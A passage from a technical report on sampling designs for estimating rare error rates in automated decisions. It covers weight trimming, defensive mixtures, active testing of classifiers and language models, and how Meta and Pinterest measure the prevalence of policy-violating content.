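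The auditor can also use one period's results to set the next period's sampling rates. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models that label online comments, proves that estimates from successive waves of sampling stay unbiased if each wave's selection probabilities depend only on information available before that wave.

Weighting each month's estimate by its number of decisions avoids a bias that arises when errors are rare and estimates are weighted by their calculated precision, as statisticians often do. A month in which reviewers happen to find few errors has both a low estimate and a small calculated variance, so precision weighting gives it too much influence. If every month has a true error rate of 0.46% and a uniform sample of 2,000, the combined estimate is on average about 5% too low over two months and about 12% too low over twelve.

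## Extreme weights, trimming and defensive mixtures

An auditor can log every inclusion probability correctly and still get an imprecise estimate if some of the probabilities are too small. Suppose the auditor in the benefits example wants to catch as many errors as possible and gives 1,800 reviews to the high band, 150 to the medium band and 50 to the low band. Reviewers find about 182 errors, 20 times as many as in a uniform sample, and the estimated error rate is unbiased. But its standard error is 0.39 percentage points, so the estimate from these 2,000 reviews is only as precise as one from a uniform sample of 306.

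The low band causes 86% of the variance, because each of its 50 reviews represents 16,000 decisions. In the 95% of months when reviewers find no error there, the estimate averages 0.38%, and the calculated standard error is typically 0.12 points, less than a third of the true one. In about a fifth of months the medium band shows no errors either, and the reported estimate is less than half the true rate, at something like 0.20% plus or minus 0.03 points. In the remaining 5% of months, a single error in the low band adds 1.6 points to the estimate. Basu's circus plan has the same problem in a more severe form. The usual 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 79% of months.

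### Kish's effective sample size

The best-known warning sign for extreme weights is a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is a decision's weight and the sums run over the reviewed decisions. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of reviews. A few very large weights dominate the sum of squares and make n_eff much smaller.

The formula assumes that every outcome has the same variance σ², whatever its weight. The weighted average then has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², the same as a plain average of n_eff outcomes. A risk-weighted audit violates this assumption by design, because it gives the largest weights to decisions that are rarely wrong, and the outcomes of those decisions vary little.

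| Reviews in high, medium and low bands | Kish's figure | True effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 244, 728, 1,028 (Neyman) | 1,495 | 3,780 |
| 667, 667, 666 | 990 | 3,060 |
| 1,150, 350, 500 | 728 | 2,060 |
| 1,800, 150, 50 | 77 | 306 |

Kish's effective sample size cannot exceed the number of reviews, so an auditor who chose designs by it would always pick the uniform sample. It works better when weights vary for reasons that have little to do with errors, such as a change in the sampling rate when reviewers were busy.

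It can still flag a dangerous design before any reviews begin. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends it for computer simulations, along with checking that the weights add up to roughly the right total and that a few observations don't dominate the calculated variance. Neither of these other checks exposes the problem in the failed design, because the weights in a stratified sample always add up to 1,000,000 and the low band contributes nothing to the calculated variance until reviewers find an error there. A better check is to put guessed error rates into the variance formula beforehand, including a pessimistic guess for the low band. If 1% of that band were wrong, the failed design would have a standard error of 1.14 points.

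### Trimming the weights

Survey statisticians often trim extreme weights by reducing every weight above some limit to that limit. They usually spread the excess over the other weights so that the total stays the same. Trimming lowers the variance but introduces a bias. NCES's *Trimming of School Base Weights*, which describes practice in a national programme of American school tests, presumes that the fall in variance more than makes up for the bias.

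The effect of trimming depends on how the weights relate to the outcomes. In *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, Potter and Zheng tested this by simulating 1,000 samples of 1,000 American census tracts each, drawn with probability proportional to population. The average weight was about 73, but one sparsely populated tract received a weight of 12,864. Trimming lowered the variance for three of the five quantities, which were only weakly related to the weights. For quantities that closely followed population, the large weights belonged to tracts with small values, so they did little harm, and trimming tended to increase the variance. It also made the confidence intervals unreliable for the quantity most closely related to population.

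Potter and Zheng therefore advise against trimming when units with large weights have very small values. This applies to audits that concentrate on likely errors, since most decisions with large weights have an outcome of zero.

An auditor who trims the weights in the failed design anyway might use a common limit, the median weight plus four or five times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Nine tenths of the reviews are in the high band and have a weight of 11.1, so the median is 11.1, the interquartile range is zero and the limit is 11.1. Trimming to that limit and spreading the excess over the high band gives an estimated error rate of about 10%.

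Spreading the excess still distorts the estimate at a limit of 4,000, which looks more sensible. If the auditor scales up the other two bands to restore the total, the estimate averages 15,400 errors instead of 4,600, because those bands have far higher error rates. If the auditor discards the excess instead, the estimate averages 4,000 errors, and its root mean squared error falls from about 3,900 to 1,800.

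Trimming seems worthwhile here, but only if the low band has few errors. In the month when 1% of the band's decisions are wrong, the trimmed estimate averages 5,800 errors, while the true number is 11,800. The auditor is then nearly ignoring the low band and runs the same risk as in cut-off sampling.

Yu, Lu and Li (2018), in *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction*, go further and set weights above the limit to zero, assuming that the excluded cases contribute little to the total. The low band contains 17% of the errors in the ordinary month and 68% in the bad one.

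### Defensive mixtures

It is safer to prevent extreme weights when drawing the sample. Hesterberg's method, the defensive mixture, spends a fixed share ρ of the reviews uniformly and the rest according to the risk-weighted design. If that design would give decision i a selection probability of qᵢ, the mixture gives it

πᵢ = ρ(n/N) + (1 − ρ)qᵢ.

Since qᵢ can't be negative, πᵢ is at least ρn/N, and so

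1/πᵢ ≤ (1/ρ) × (N/n).

No weight can exceed 1/ρ times the uniform weight. In the benefits example, the uniform weight is 500, so if half the reviews are drawn uniformly, no weight exceeds 1,000.

This also limits the variance. For decisions that are either right or wrong, the Horvitz–Thompson variance under Poisson sampling is Σ yᵢ/πᵢ − Σ yᵢ. When reviewers see only a small share of decisions, the first sum is much larger than the second, and the limit on the weights keeps it below 1/ρ times its value in a uniform sample. Similarly, πᵢ is at least (1 − ρ)qᵢ, so the variance is at most about 1/(1 − ρ) times that of the risk-weighted design alone. With equal shares, the variance is at most about double that of the better design, even if the auditor doesn't know which one is better.

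Suppose the auditor draws half of the failed design's 2,000 reviews uniformly. Those 1,000 reviews include about 20 high-risk, 180 medium-risk and 800 low-risk cases, and the other 1,000 include 900, 75 and 25. The totals are 920, 255 and 825. The variance is then about 9% below that of a uniform sample, and reviewers still find about 95 errors. The largest weight is 970.

The auditor must use both parts of the design to calculate a single weight for each decision. Every review in the low band gets a weight of 800,000/825, whichever part selected it. If the auditor made a separate estimate from the 1,000 targeted reviews, each of the 25 in the low band would represent 32,000 decisions. Hesterberg also recommends fixing the number of cases drawn from each part instead of leaving the split to chance.

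The limit helps most when each decision has its own score, because an error that the system scored as very unlikely can then get a very large weight. Suppose a new type of claim adds 1,000 decisions to the month, and 200 of them are wrong, but the system gives each of the 1,000 a one-in-a-million chance of error. Under the square-root rule, each of these errors found would add nearly 25,000 to the estimate, and the standard error would rise from 0.11 to 0.25 points. If a fifth of the reviews were drawn uniformly, each error found would add about 2,300, and the standard error would be 0.13 points, below the 0.15 of a fully uniform sample.

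Hesterberg developed the method to help an electricity company decide how much oil to store for the winter. Shortages happened in only about 0.3% of simulated winters, so most ordinary simulations gave no information about them. Hesterberg drew half the winters from the ordinary distribution and half from distributions that made shortages likely. This mixture estimated the average cost of shortages more than 200 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. It estimated most other quantities, such as the oil left in December, about as precisely as ordinary simulation did. Without the ordinary half, the standard estimator would have been about 3,000 times less efficient for those other quantities.

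Audits gain much less, because a risk score can't direct reviewers to errors as accurately. But the mixture still protects estimates of other quantities. It also gives the auditor 825 reviews, instead of 50, for estimating the low band's own error rate.

In a simulation, a targeted design can be almost perfect, and mixing it with ordinary draws can then raise the variance many times over. Owen and Zhou (2000) prevent this with a regression adjustment, described in He and Owen's *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), that uses the known total of each design's selection probabilities over the whole population. With the best adjustment, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the best design's share of the draws alone. A stratified audit gains nothing from this adjustment, because its weights already reproduce the size of every band exactly.

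### Choosing the uniform share

The table shows how the failed design changes as the uniform share grows. The last column is for the month when 1% of the low band is wrong.

| Uniform share | Largest weight | Errors found on average | Standard error (points) | Standard error, bad month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16,000 | 182 | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 3,900 | 164 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 1,550 | 130 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
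| 50% | 970 | 95 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 620 | 44 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 500 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The first few uniform reviews help the most. Drawing 10% of the reviews uniformly cuts the standard error by more than 40%, and reviewers still find 164 errors.

A uniform share also raises the variance only slightly when the risk-weighted design is already good. A 20% uniform share raises the variance of the Neyman split by 1.4%, and a 30% share raises it by 3%. In the bad month, the Neyman split alone has a variance 16% above that of a uniform sample, and a 30% uniform share reduces the excess to 3%.

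Hesterberg generally uses shares between 10% and 50%, with the larger ones for difficult problems, where the targeted design may fit badly or the statistician wants to estimate many quantities. Hesterberg found that the exact share matters little unless it is close to zero. But it mattered a lot in one of Yu and colleagues' examples, where a 50% share gave about ten times the mean squared error of a 10% share. The targeted design in that example matched the problem almost perfectly except at the edges, so most of the ordinary draws were wasted. A targeted design can't fit that well in an audit of right-or-wrong decisions. Even with the correct error rates, the Neyman split has 53% of a uniform sample's variance, so a large uniform share sacrifices much less precision.

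The auditor can also estimate the best share from earlier reviews. The variance is a convex function of the shares, as He and Owen proved, so a computer searching for the lowest variance can't get stuck at a false minimum. This also holds for mixtures of more than two designs, such as a uniform sample combined with one design for counting errors and another for measuring harm.

When errors are rare, though, a uniform share chosen from the earlier reviews can be too small. If those reviews include no errors from the low band, Neyman's formula would give that band no reviews, and a search that starts from the Neyman split would choose a uniform share of zero. The auditor should therefore set a minimum share in advance, perhaps 20%, and use the data only to raise it.

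### Learning the mix from data

Zrnic and Candès made half the mixture uniform by default in their active inference experiments. Li and colleagues choose the share from data instead, and they also consider another way of mixing. In their geometric mixture, the selection probabilities are proportional to

qᵢ^(1 − ρ),

so a larger ρ brings them closer together. If qᵢ is proportional to the probability of error, ρ = 1/2 gives the square-root rule. In the benefits example, this has 53% of the variance of a uniform sample, and an equal defensive mixture of the same two designs has 57%. The geometric mixture was also the best of the three that Li and colleagues compared on survey data, and they recommend it as the default. But it puts no limit on the weights, since a tiny probability stays small after taking its square root. An auditor can take the square root first and then add a uniform share.

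To choose ρ, Li and colleagues first estimate the average squared prediction error for each case, êᵢ², which is the estimated average of (yᵢ − fᵢ)², where fᵢ is the model's prediction. They then try many values of ρ by computer and pick the one that minimises Σ êᵢ²/πᵢ, the part of the variance that depends on the design.

This fails if the same estimates also determined the risk-weighted design. As with the square-root rule, probabilities proportional to êᵢ always minimise that sum, so the computer would choose no uniform share however bad the estimates were. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the estimates may be wrong by up to a total amount c, and minimise the worst case. Let c limit the square root of the sum of squared mistakes. The quantity to minimise is then

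Σ êᵢ²/πᵢ + c√(Σ 1/πᵢ²),

with both sums over all the cases. The second term penalises large weights wherever they occur, even where the estimates suggest no errors at all. If c is zero, the computer trusts the estimates completely, and as c grows, the design approaches a uniform sample. Li and colleagues choose c by cross-validation, which tests each value on labelled cases left out when fitting the estimates.

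One test of the method used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 American presidential election. It estimated the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, using a model's predictions for everyone and the real answers of a selected few. When the model had little training data, sampling by its uncertainty was less precise than uniform sampling, and its precision varied greatly between repeated draws. The mixed design was more precise than either. In a second test, the automatically chosen uniform share was large when there were few answers from which to estimate the errors, and it shrank as more answers came in.

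The text-annotation tests used labels and stated confidence levels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They estimated the share of news articles with a right-wing slant, the share of headlines containing misinformation, and the effect of hedging words on whether online requests seemed polite. Sampling in proportion to the model's stated doubt often gave wide intervals, because overconfident answers had very small selection probabilities. The mixed design was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or sampling by doubt alone, and sometimes it was much better than both.

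In a simulation with 7,000 cases and 1,400 labels, Li and colleagues deliberately made the error estimates too low for some cases and too high for the others. Sampling by these estimates was equivalent to 1,213 uniformly sampled labels, and the mixed design was equivalent to 1,491.

They guarantee that the mixed design's variance is no larger than that of either design it combines, but only in the limit of large samples and only if the chosen ρ converges to the best one. Their conditions for this include accurately learning the size of the prediction errors for every type of case and keeping selection probabilities above a minimum. They also warn that a bad choice of c can leave the design too close to uniform or too far from it.

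These conditions are hard to meet when errors are rare because, as with small pilots, the sample may contain no errors. In the benefits example, about 40% of uniform samples of 200 would contain none.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* describes OPAL (Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels), which replaces the single number ρ with a flexible, smooth curve that maps the model's uncertainty score to a probability of selection. OPAL uses the curve with the lowest estimated variance among those that stay within the budget. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find this curve. Cases with similar uncertainty get similar probabilities, which reduces the influence of any single bad score. The curve also doesn't have to rise with uncertainty, which helps when the scores are misleading.

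The main test used 19,596 chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts were in patients under and over 40. OPAL's estimates were about as precise as estimates made without predictions from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels. They were also more precise than estimates from a design that was half uniform and half proportional to uncertainty. But a third of the patients had enlarged hearts, so this was a much easier problem than estimating an error rate of 0.46%. OPAL also sets no fixed limit on the weights, so the curve can still give a whole group of cases a very low sampling probability if the group's estimated uncertainty is close to zero.

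Theory is starting to account for the error that comes from learning a sampling rule. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) bounds the total error at any sample size. Part of that error comes from the final sample and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. The rest comes from mistakes in the learned rule and depends on how much earlier data the statistician had. The bounds also show how the defensive share trades protection against accuracy. They apply to numerical integration, where the statistician can calculate the target density, so an auditor would have to adapt them before using them to set ρ.

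### Intervals that still miss

A limit on the weights doesn't ensure that reviewers find any of the errors in the low band. With the equal mixture of 920, 255 and 825 reviews, they find no error from that band in 44% of months. The usual 95% interval contains the true rate in about 88% of months, compared with 79% for the failed design, and when it misses, it is nearly always too low. The Neyman split is only slightly better, at roughly 90%. For the new type of claim with one-in-a-million scores, a 20% uniform share finds one of the 200 errors in about one month in twelve. In the other months, neither the estimate nor its standard error reflects those errors. Koomullil's coverage results without a floor on the probabilities show the same problem.

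Limited weights allow the auditor to use a more reliable interval. Dividing each weighted outcome by the largest possible weight gives a value between 0 and 1, like a taint in a financial audit. Gaffke's limit then applies, provided the auditor draws decisions independently and with replacement instead of fixing the number in each band. Suppose the auditor samples from an equal mixture and finds 92 errors in the high band, three in the medium band and one in the low band. The estimate is 0.51%, and Gaffke's upper 95% limit is about 0.94%, compared with 0.77% from the usual formula.

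This limit becomes more conservative as the uniform share shrinks. If 2,000 reviews found no errors, the upper limit would be 0.15% for a uniform sample, 0.30% for an equal mixture and 1.5% for a mixture with a 10% uniform share.

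## Using classifier scores to choose which decisions to review, from 2010

Machine-learning researchers came to these designs while trying to measure a classifier's error rate on new cases. A company that installs a classifier, such as a spam filter, can't rely on the error rate its supplier quotes, because its own cases may differ from the supplier's or may have changed since, so it has to pay people to check new ones. The classifier already gives a confidence for every case, and researchers used it to decide which cases people should check. They call this "importance sampling", and the correct answers that people supply "labels".

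### Optimal probabilities for an error rate

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived the selection probabilities that minimise the variance of the Hájek estimator. Let eᵢ be the classifier's own estimate of the chance that decision i is wrong, and R the average of these estimates. The probabilities are proportional to

√(eᵢ(1 − 2R) + R²),

which is the square root of the expected value of (yᵢ − R)².

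When errors are rare, this is almost the square-root rule, but a decision with eᵢ = 0 still has some chance of selection. For the new type of claim with one-in-a-million scores, each error found adds about 5,300 to the estimated total, instead of nearly 25,000 under the square-root rule. This protection is weaker if the classifier is overconfident about everything, because it depends on R, which also comes from the classifier.

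Sawade and colleagues trained a spam filter on emails received up to February 2008 and estimated its error rate on later emails. The rate was 2.45%, and an estimate from 70 labels chosen using the filter's scores was about as accurate as one from 200 labels chosen uniformly. They also tried naive Bayes, a classifier that treats every word as independent evidence and so gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when it is wrong. Score-based selection rarely picked these high-confidence mistakes, and uniform sampling gave more accurate estimates.

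### Learning the probabilities from labels

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, extended the method to the F-measure, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors that are flagged. The checker in the benefits example flags 8,657 decisions, and 3,680 of these are among the 4,600 wrong ones. Its F-measure is

2 × 3,680/(8,657 + 4,600) = 56%.

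The F-measure leaves out the huge number of correct decisions that the checker rightly does not flag. The best sample for estimating it would have about 540 flagged decisions and 1,460 unflagged ones, compared with 248 and 1,752 for the error rate.

These probabilities depend on the F-measure itself and on the true error rates, which are both unknown. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) therefore presents a sampler, OASIS, that updates the probabilities after every label. It is for software that decides whether records in two databases describe the same thing, such as one product listed by two shops. In one of the paper's datasets, non-matching pairs outnumbered matching ones by 3,381 to 1.

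OASIS groups the pairs into strata by similarity score and uses the average score in each stratum as a first guess of its share of matches. Each new label updates that guess, the estimated F-measure and the probabilities for the next draw. A labelled pair keeps the weight set by the probabilities in force when OASIS drew it. Marchant and Rubinstein proved that the estimate converges to the true value if every pair always has some chance of selection. In their tests, they ensured this by spreading 0.1% of the selection probability uniformly over all pairs. That share meets the proof's condition, but it allows weights up to 1,000 times those of a uniform sample.

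OASIS reduced the number of labels needed by up to 83%. When the scores were not calibrated probabilities, a fixed design based on them lost much more precision than OASIS did. But no design was better than uniform sampling on a set of tweets split equally between two classes. OASIS can also be slow to settle. In one run on 53,753 pairs, its estimated match rates settled after about 4,000 labels and its selection probabilities after about 8,500. An auditor with 2,000 reviews a month would have to carry the estimates over from month to month.

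### Active testing and the second model

In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any measure of performance, including losses that count confident mistakes more heavily. They draw cases one at a time without replacement, with each case's probability of selection proportional to its expected loss. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts that loss and can learn from each new label.

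To correct for the selection, they weight each label. With N cases and M labels in total, a case drawn m-th with probability q gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If the draw is uniform, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. With 1,000 cases and 100 labels, the first case drawn has a weight of 0.19 if its probability was ten times the uniform probability, and 9.1 if it was a tenth. When people label every case, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is exact.

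For a plain error rate, the expected loss is the probability of error p, and in the benefits example sampling in proportion to p is no better than uniform sampling. Yet Kossen and colleagues found that active testing needed far fewer labels than uniform sampling to estimate accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Perhaps the surrogate's probabilities were compressed, which would have had much the same effect as taking their square roots. For their main loss measure, uniform sampling needed about four times as many labels as active testing on the simpler image sets and about twice as many on the harder CIFAR-100.

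The choice of surrogate made a large difference. A neural network trained on only 250 pictures of clothing predicted its own mistakes poorly, so sampling by its uncertainty was worse than uniform sampling. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that test because its mistakes differed from the network's. On CIFAR-100, the classifier underestimated its loss on some pictures by orders of magnitude, and a group of similar networks detected most of these cases. An auditor should therefore prefer a second model's scores to those of the system under audit.

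### Stratifying by predicted error

Many teams order all their labels from a contractor at once, so they can't use early labels to decide what to sample next. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) studied designs for this situation in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They predict the chance that each answer is right, divide the predictions into ten strata with k-means, a standard clustering method, and sample each stratum in proportion to its size. If the predictions are calibrated, k-means on the predictions alone gives the best possible strata for proportional allocation, so also clustering on image content doesn't improve them.

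This was tested on an image classifier called CLIP, with a larger version of CLIP making the predictions. Compared with a uniform sample, precision improved about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and fivefold on a set of car photographs. It did not improve on Dmlab Frames, where the predictions for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped.

Proportional allocation can give a tenfold gain only if the strata explain about 90% of the variance in whether answers are right. In the benefits example, the bands explain 4% of that variance, so proportional allocation, which Fogliato and colleagues recommend as the default, helps little.

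As in Koomullil's grant study, the difference estimator added almost nothing when the sample was already stratified by the predictions, so stratification alone suffices if the strata are narrow. On a uniform sample, the difference estimator with calibrated predictions gave about the same gain as stratifying would have.

Calibrating the predictions made little difference to the strata but a large difference to Neyman allocation. With uncalibrated predictions, Neyman allocation was sometimes worse than a uniform sample. On one image set, it assigned too few labels to the stratum where the predictions were almost certain, although the classifier's results there varied considerably. With calibrated predictions from the larger model, it always did at least as well as a uniform sample. But Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the predictions on half of each fully labelled dataset, and few auditors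 have that many labels.

### Combining strata with score-weighted draws

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, use both methods at once. They work at Amazon and also assume that a team orders its labels in one batch. They use proportional allocation, because the team doesn't know the variances within strata. Within a stratum, each draw selects decision i with a probability qᵢ proportional to its score raised to some power. The estimate is

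p̂ = Σ W_h (1/n_h) Σ yᵢ/(N_hqᵢ),

which applies the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator in each stratum and is unbiased.

Two conditions determine whether the combination beats the designs it is made from. Let T_h be the variance of yᵢ/(N_hqᵢ) for one draw in stratum h, and S_h² the variance for a uniform draw. The combination is more precise than proportional stratification if

Σ W_h(T_h − S_h²) < 0.

The scores can therefore be misleading in some strata, as long as they help enough in others.

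The other comparison is with score-weighted sampling without strata. Let r_h be the share of that design's draws that fall in stratum h. The combination is at least as precise if

Σ W_h(W_h/r_h − 1)T_h + B ≥ 0, where B = Σ W_h²p_h²/r_h − p².

This formula corrects the published one, which assumes that the average weighted outcome in a stratum equals its error rate. That is true only when r_h = W_h. B is the variance between strata, which stratifying removes, and it is never negative. The first sum is negative when sampling by score would put extra reviews in the strata with the most variance, because proportional allocation removes those extra reviews.

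This happens in the benefits example if the score bands serve as strata. All decisions in a band have the same score, so the combination is just proportional stratification. Its relative efficiency (the uniform sample's variance divided by its own) is 1.05, compared with 1.88 for score-weighted sampling with the square-root rule and no strata. The auditor can avoid this loss by setting n_h = nr_h, so that the scores also determine how many reviews each stratum gets. The variance is then lower than that of score-weighted sampling without strata by B/n, so apart from the effect of rounding, adding strata can't increase the variance.

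The table gives relative efficiencies from Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's six datasets. MNIST and Digits contain handwritten numerals, and the industrial data come from a classifier in commercial use.

| Data | Error rate | Reviews | Stratified | Score-weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
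| MNIST | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 40 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains are on the two datasets with the fewest errors, but a low error rate does not guarantee a gain. On the breast-cancer data, score-weighted sampling alone was worse than a uniform sample, though adding strata made it better than uniform. That test set has only 285 cases and seven errors, so a different classifier could easily give a different result.

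On Digits, score-weighted sampling did better with 80 reviews, and again in a second setup, by 1.65 to 1.13. The strata there were based partly on the classifier's confidence, so proportional allocation probably took reviews away from the doubtful cases, as it does with the bands in the benefits example.

Some of the other differences may be noise. The relative efficiency of a fixed design should hardly depend on the number of reviews, but on the credit data the combination's ranged from 0.87 to 1.42 across eight sample sizes and was below 1 at four of them. The table shows the highest of the eight values, and their average is about 1.09. On the industrial data with 2,500 reviews, score-weighted sampling's lead is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

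Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also compared the combination with designs that learn from labels. On MNIST, with scores raised to the power of one quarter, the combination reached 8.97 with 100 reviews and 9.27 with 1,400, while an adaptive importance sampler reached 10.31 and 12.82. With square roots of the scores instead, the combination reached 14.36 with 100 reviews and beat the adaptive sampler at every size up to 600, the largest they reported for that power. Choosing a better power helped more than learning from labels did. On the breast-cancer data, an adaptive stratified design clearly beat the combination only with 40 reviews.

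### Language models and confident errors

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate learns the task from examples in its prompt and needs no retraining as labels arrive. It can also be smaller than the model under test. They could choose good cases without first running the model under test on them.

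Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted this method to models that write out full answers, but the adapted version did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. A better measure of uncertainty did not fix the problem. The smaller model was often confident about questions that were hard for the larger one, so those questions had a low chance of selection and a very large weight when selected.

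In the benefits example, the Neyman split stays more precise than a uniform sample until the low band's error rate reaches about 0.58%, nearly six times the assumed rate. By then, the band rated safest contains 55% of all errors. A design with a separate probability for every decision can fail much sooner, as it did with the new type of claim.

Liu and colleagues therefore went back to strata. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the others form four more according to how much the answers differ. The number of labels for each stratum is proportional to

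N_h(√(a_h(1 − a_h)) + 0.75),

where a_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one.

The square root is never more than 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate can be more than five thirds of another's. With 70 labels, this cautious rule reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. Across the tests, it needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision. In the benefits example, with the true error rates in place of 1 − a_h, the rule would reduce the variance by 16%, compared with 47% for the full Neyman split. An auditor of rare errors should probably use a constant well below 0.75, because the low band's standard deviation is only 0.03 and adding 0.75 removes most of the relative difference between the bands' sampling rates.

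## Measuring missed violations on content platforms, from 2017

When a moderation system leaves up a post that breaks the rules, nobody may ever report the error. Platforms estimate how much they miss by sampling what users see. Their usual measure is prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule:

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ.

Here Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Prevalence is a harm-weighted error rate that treats every view of a violating item as equally harmful.

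Meta's *Prevalence*, a guide to the company's measurements on Facebook and Instagram, explains that Meta counts views because a violating post may reach a million people or nobody. Suppose 1,000 posts get 1,000,000 views in a day, and ten of the posts break a rule. Nine of the ten get 10 views each, and the other gets 4,910. Then 1% of posts are violations, but prevalence is 0.5%. If the system had removed the popular post before anyone saw it, prevalence would have been about 0.01%, even with the other nine violations still up.

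The measure includes views that violating content received before it was removed, so late removals raise prevalence. It doesn't count wrongful removals, so a platform could lower its prevalence by removing far too much content.

### Meta's samples and ml_sampler

Meta draws a sample of views, and reviewers label the whole post shown in each one. For some content rules, the company samples more heavily where violations are more likely. For example, if violations got more views in Groups than in the main Feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. Under Neyman allocation, a part of the site where violations are four times as common should have about twice the sampling rate.

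The company reports a 95% range, and its guide gives the example of 18 to 20 violating views per 10,000. A plain random sample would need about 730,000 reviewed views to produce a range that narrow. For very rare violations, the company reports only an upper limit, such as 0.04% in the guide's terrorist propaganda example. A random sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would support that limit.

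Some views cannot be sampled. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but it excludes private messages and covers less for some rules. If it covered 90% of views, and prevalence were 0.19% in those views and 1% in the rest, overall prevalence would be 0.27%.

Facebook engineers developed *ml_sampler*, an open-source package, between 2017 and 2020 to estimate how much spam remained on the platform. As spam became rarer, reviewers spent most of their time on harmless items, and the error bars grew large relative to the estimate. The package oversamples items that a classifier scores highly and reduces their weights in the estimate to compensate.

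The engineers compared three designs. The first sampled items in proportion to a measure of size alone, such as views. The second sampled in proportion to the classifier's score. This gave the narrowest error bars when the classifier was good, but higher variance when it was poor. The third sampled roughly equally across the range of scores, much like the equal split between score bands in the benefits example, and was the best compromise on their data.

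### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. The population is every item that got at least one view that day. For the draw, each item has the size

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν (sⱼ^γ + ε),

where sⱼ is a risk score from the platform's safety models. The exposure exponent ν controls how much views affect the chance of selection, and the score exponent γ does the same for the risk score. The floor ε keeps items with very low scores in the draw. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

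If both exponents are 0, every item is equally likely to be sampled. If ν is 1 and γ is 0, the chance is proportional to views. Pinterest uses 1 for both, so an item with a score of 0.8 is about eight times as likely to be sampled as one with the same views and a score of 0.1.

A weighted reservoir draws a fixed number of items each day, and a language model labels them, with people checking a random subset. Write pᵢ for the size of sampled item i divided by the total of all sizes. The estimate is the ratio

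θ̂ = (Σ CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ)/(Σ Cᵢ/pᵢ),

summed over the sample. When ν is 1, the views cancel and each item counts in proportion to 1/(sᵢ^γ + ε). Suppose a sample contains a violating item with a score of 0.8 and two harmless ones with scores of 0.2 and 0.1. With γ at 1 and a negligible floor, they count 1.25, 5 and 10. The estimate is 1.25/16.25, or 7.7%, although a third of the sample is violating.

The analyst can also use the same sample to estimate prevalence within any segment, such as a country or the search page. The system stores how many of each sampled item's views came from each segment, and the analyst replaces Cᵢ with that number in both sums, leaving pᵢ unchanged. If the logs contain the segment's total views, the analyst can divide by that total instead of estimating it. However, a segment with 1% of the views and average prevalence has an interval roughly ten times as wide as the overall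 one.

When ν is 1, the floor ε works like a defensive mixture in which part of the sample is drawn by views alone. That part is ε/(s̄ + ε) of the sample, where s̄ is the average of s^γ over all views. If s̄ is 0.2, a floor of 0.05 gives a share of 20%. Dobi and colleagues recommend a small floor below the lowest observed score, and they use one millionth in their simulations. A floor that small gives every item some chance of being sampled, but almost no protection when a violating item wrongly gets a very low score.

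### More violations and narrower intervals

Over a year of daily production runs, adding the score to the sampling design raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence of violations confidential.

Finding more violations does not guarantee a more precise estimate, as with sampling in proportion to expected errors in the benefits example. If a score-based design finds L times as many violations as sampling by views, its variance is at best about 1/L as large and may be no smaller. The production figures could therefore go with a large gain in precision or none.

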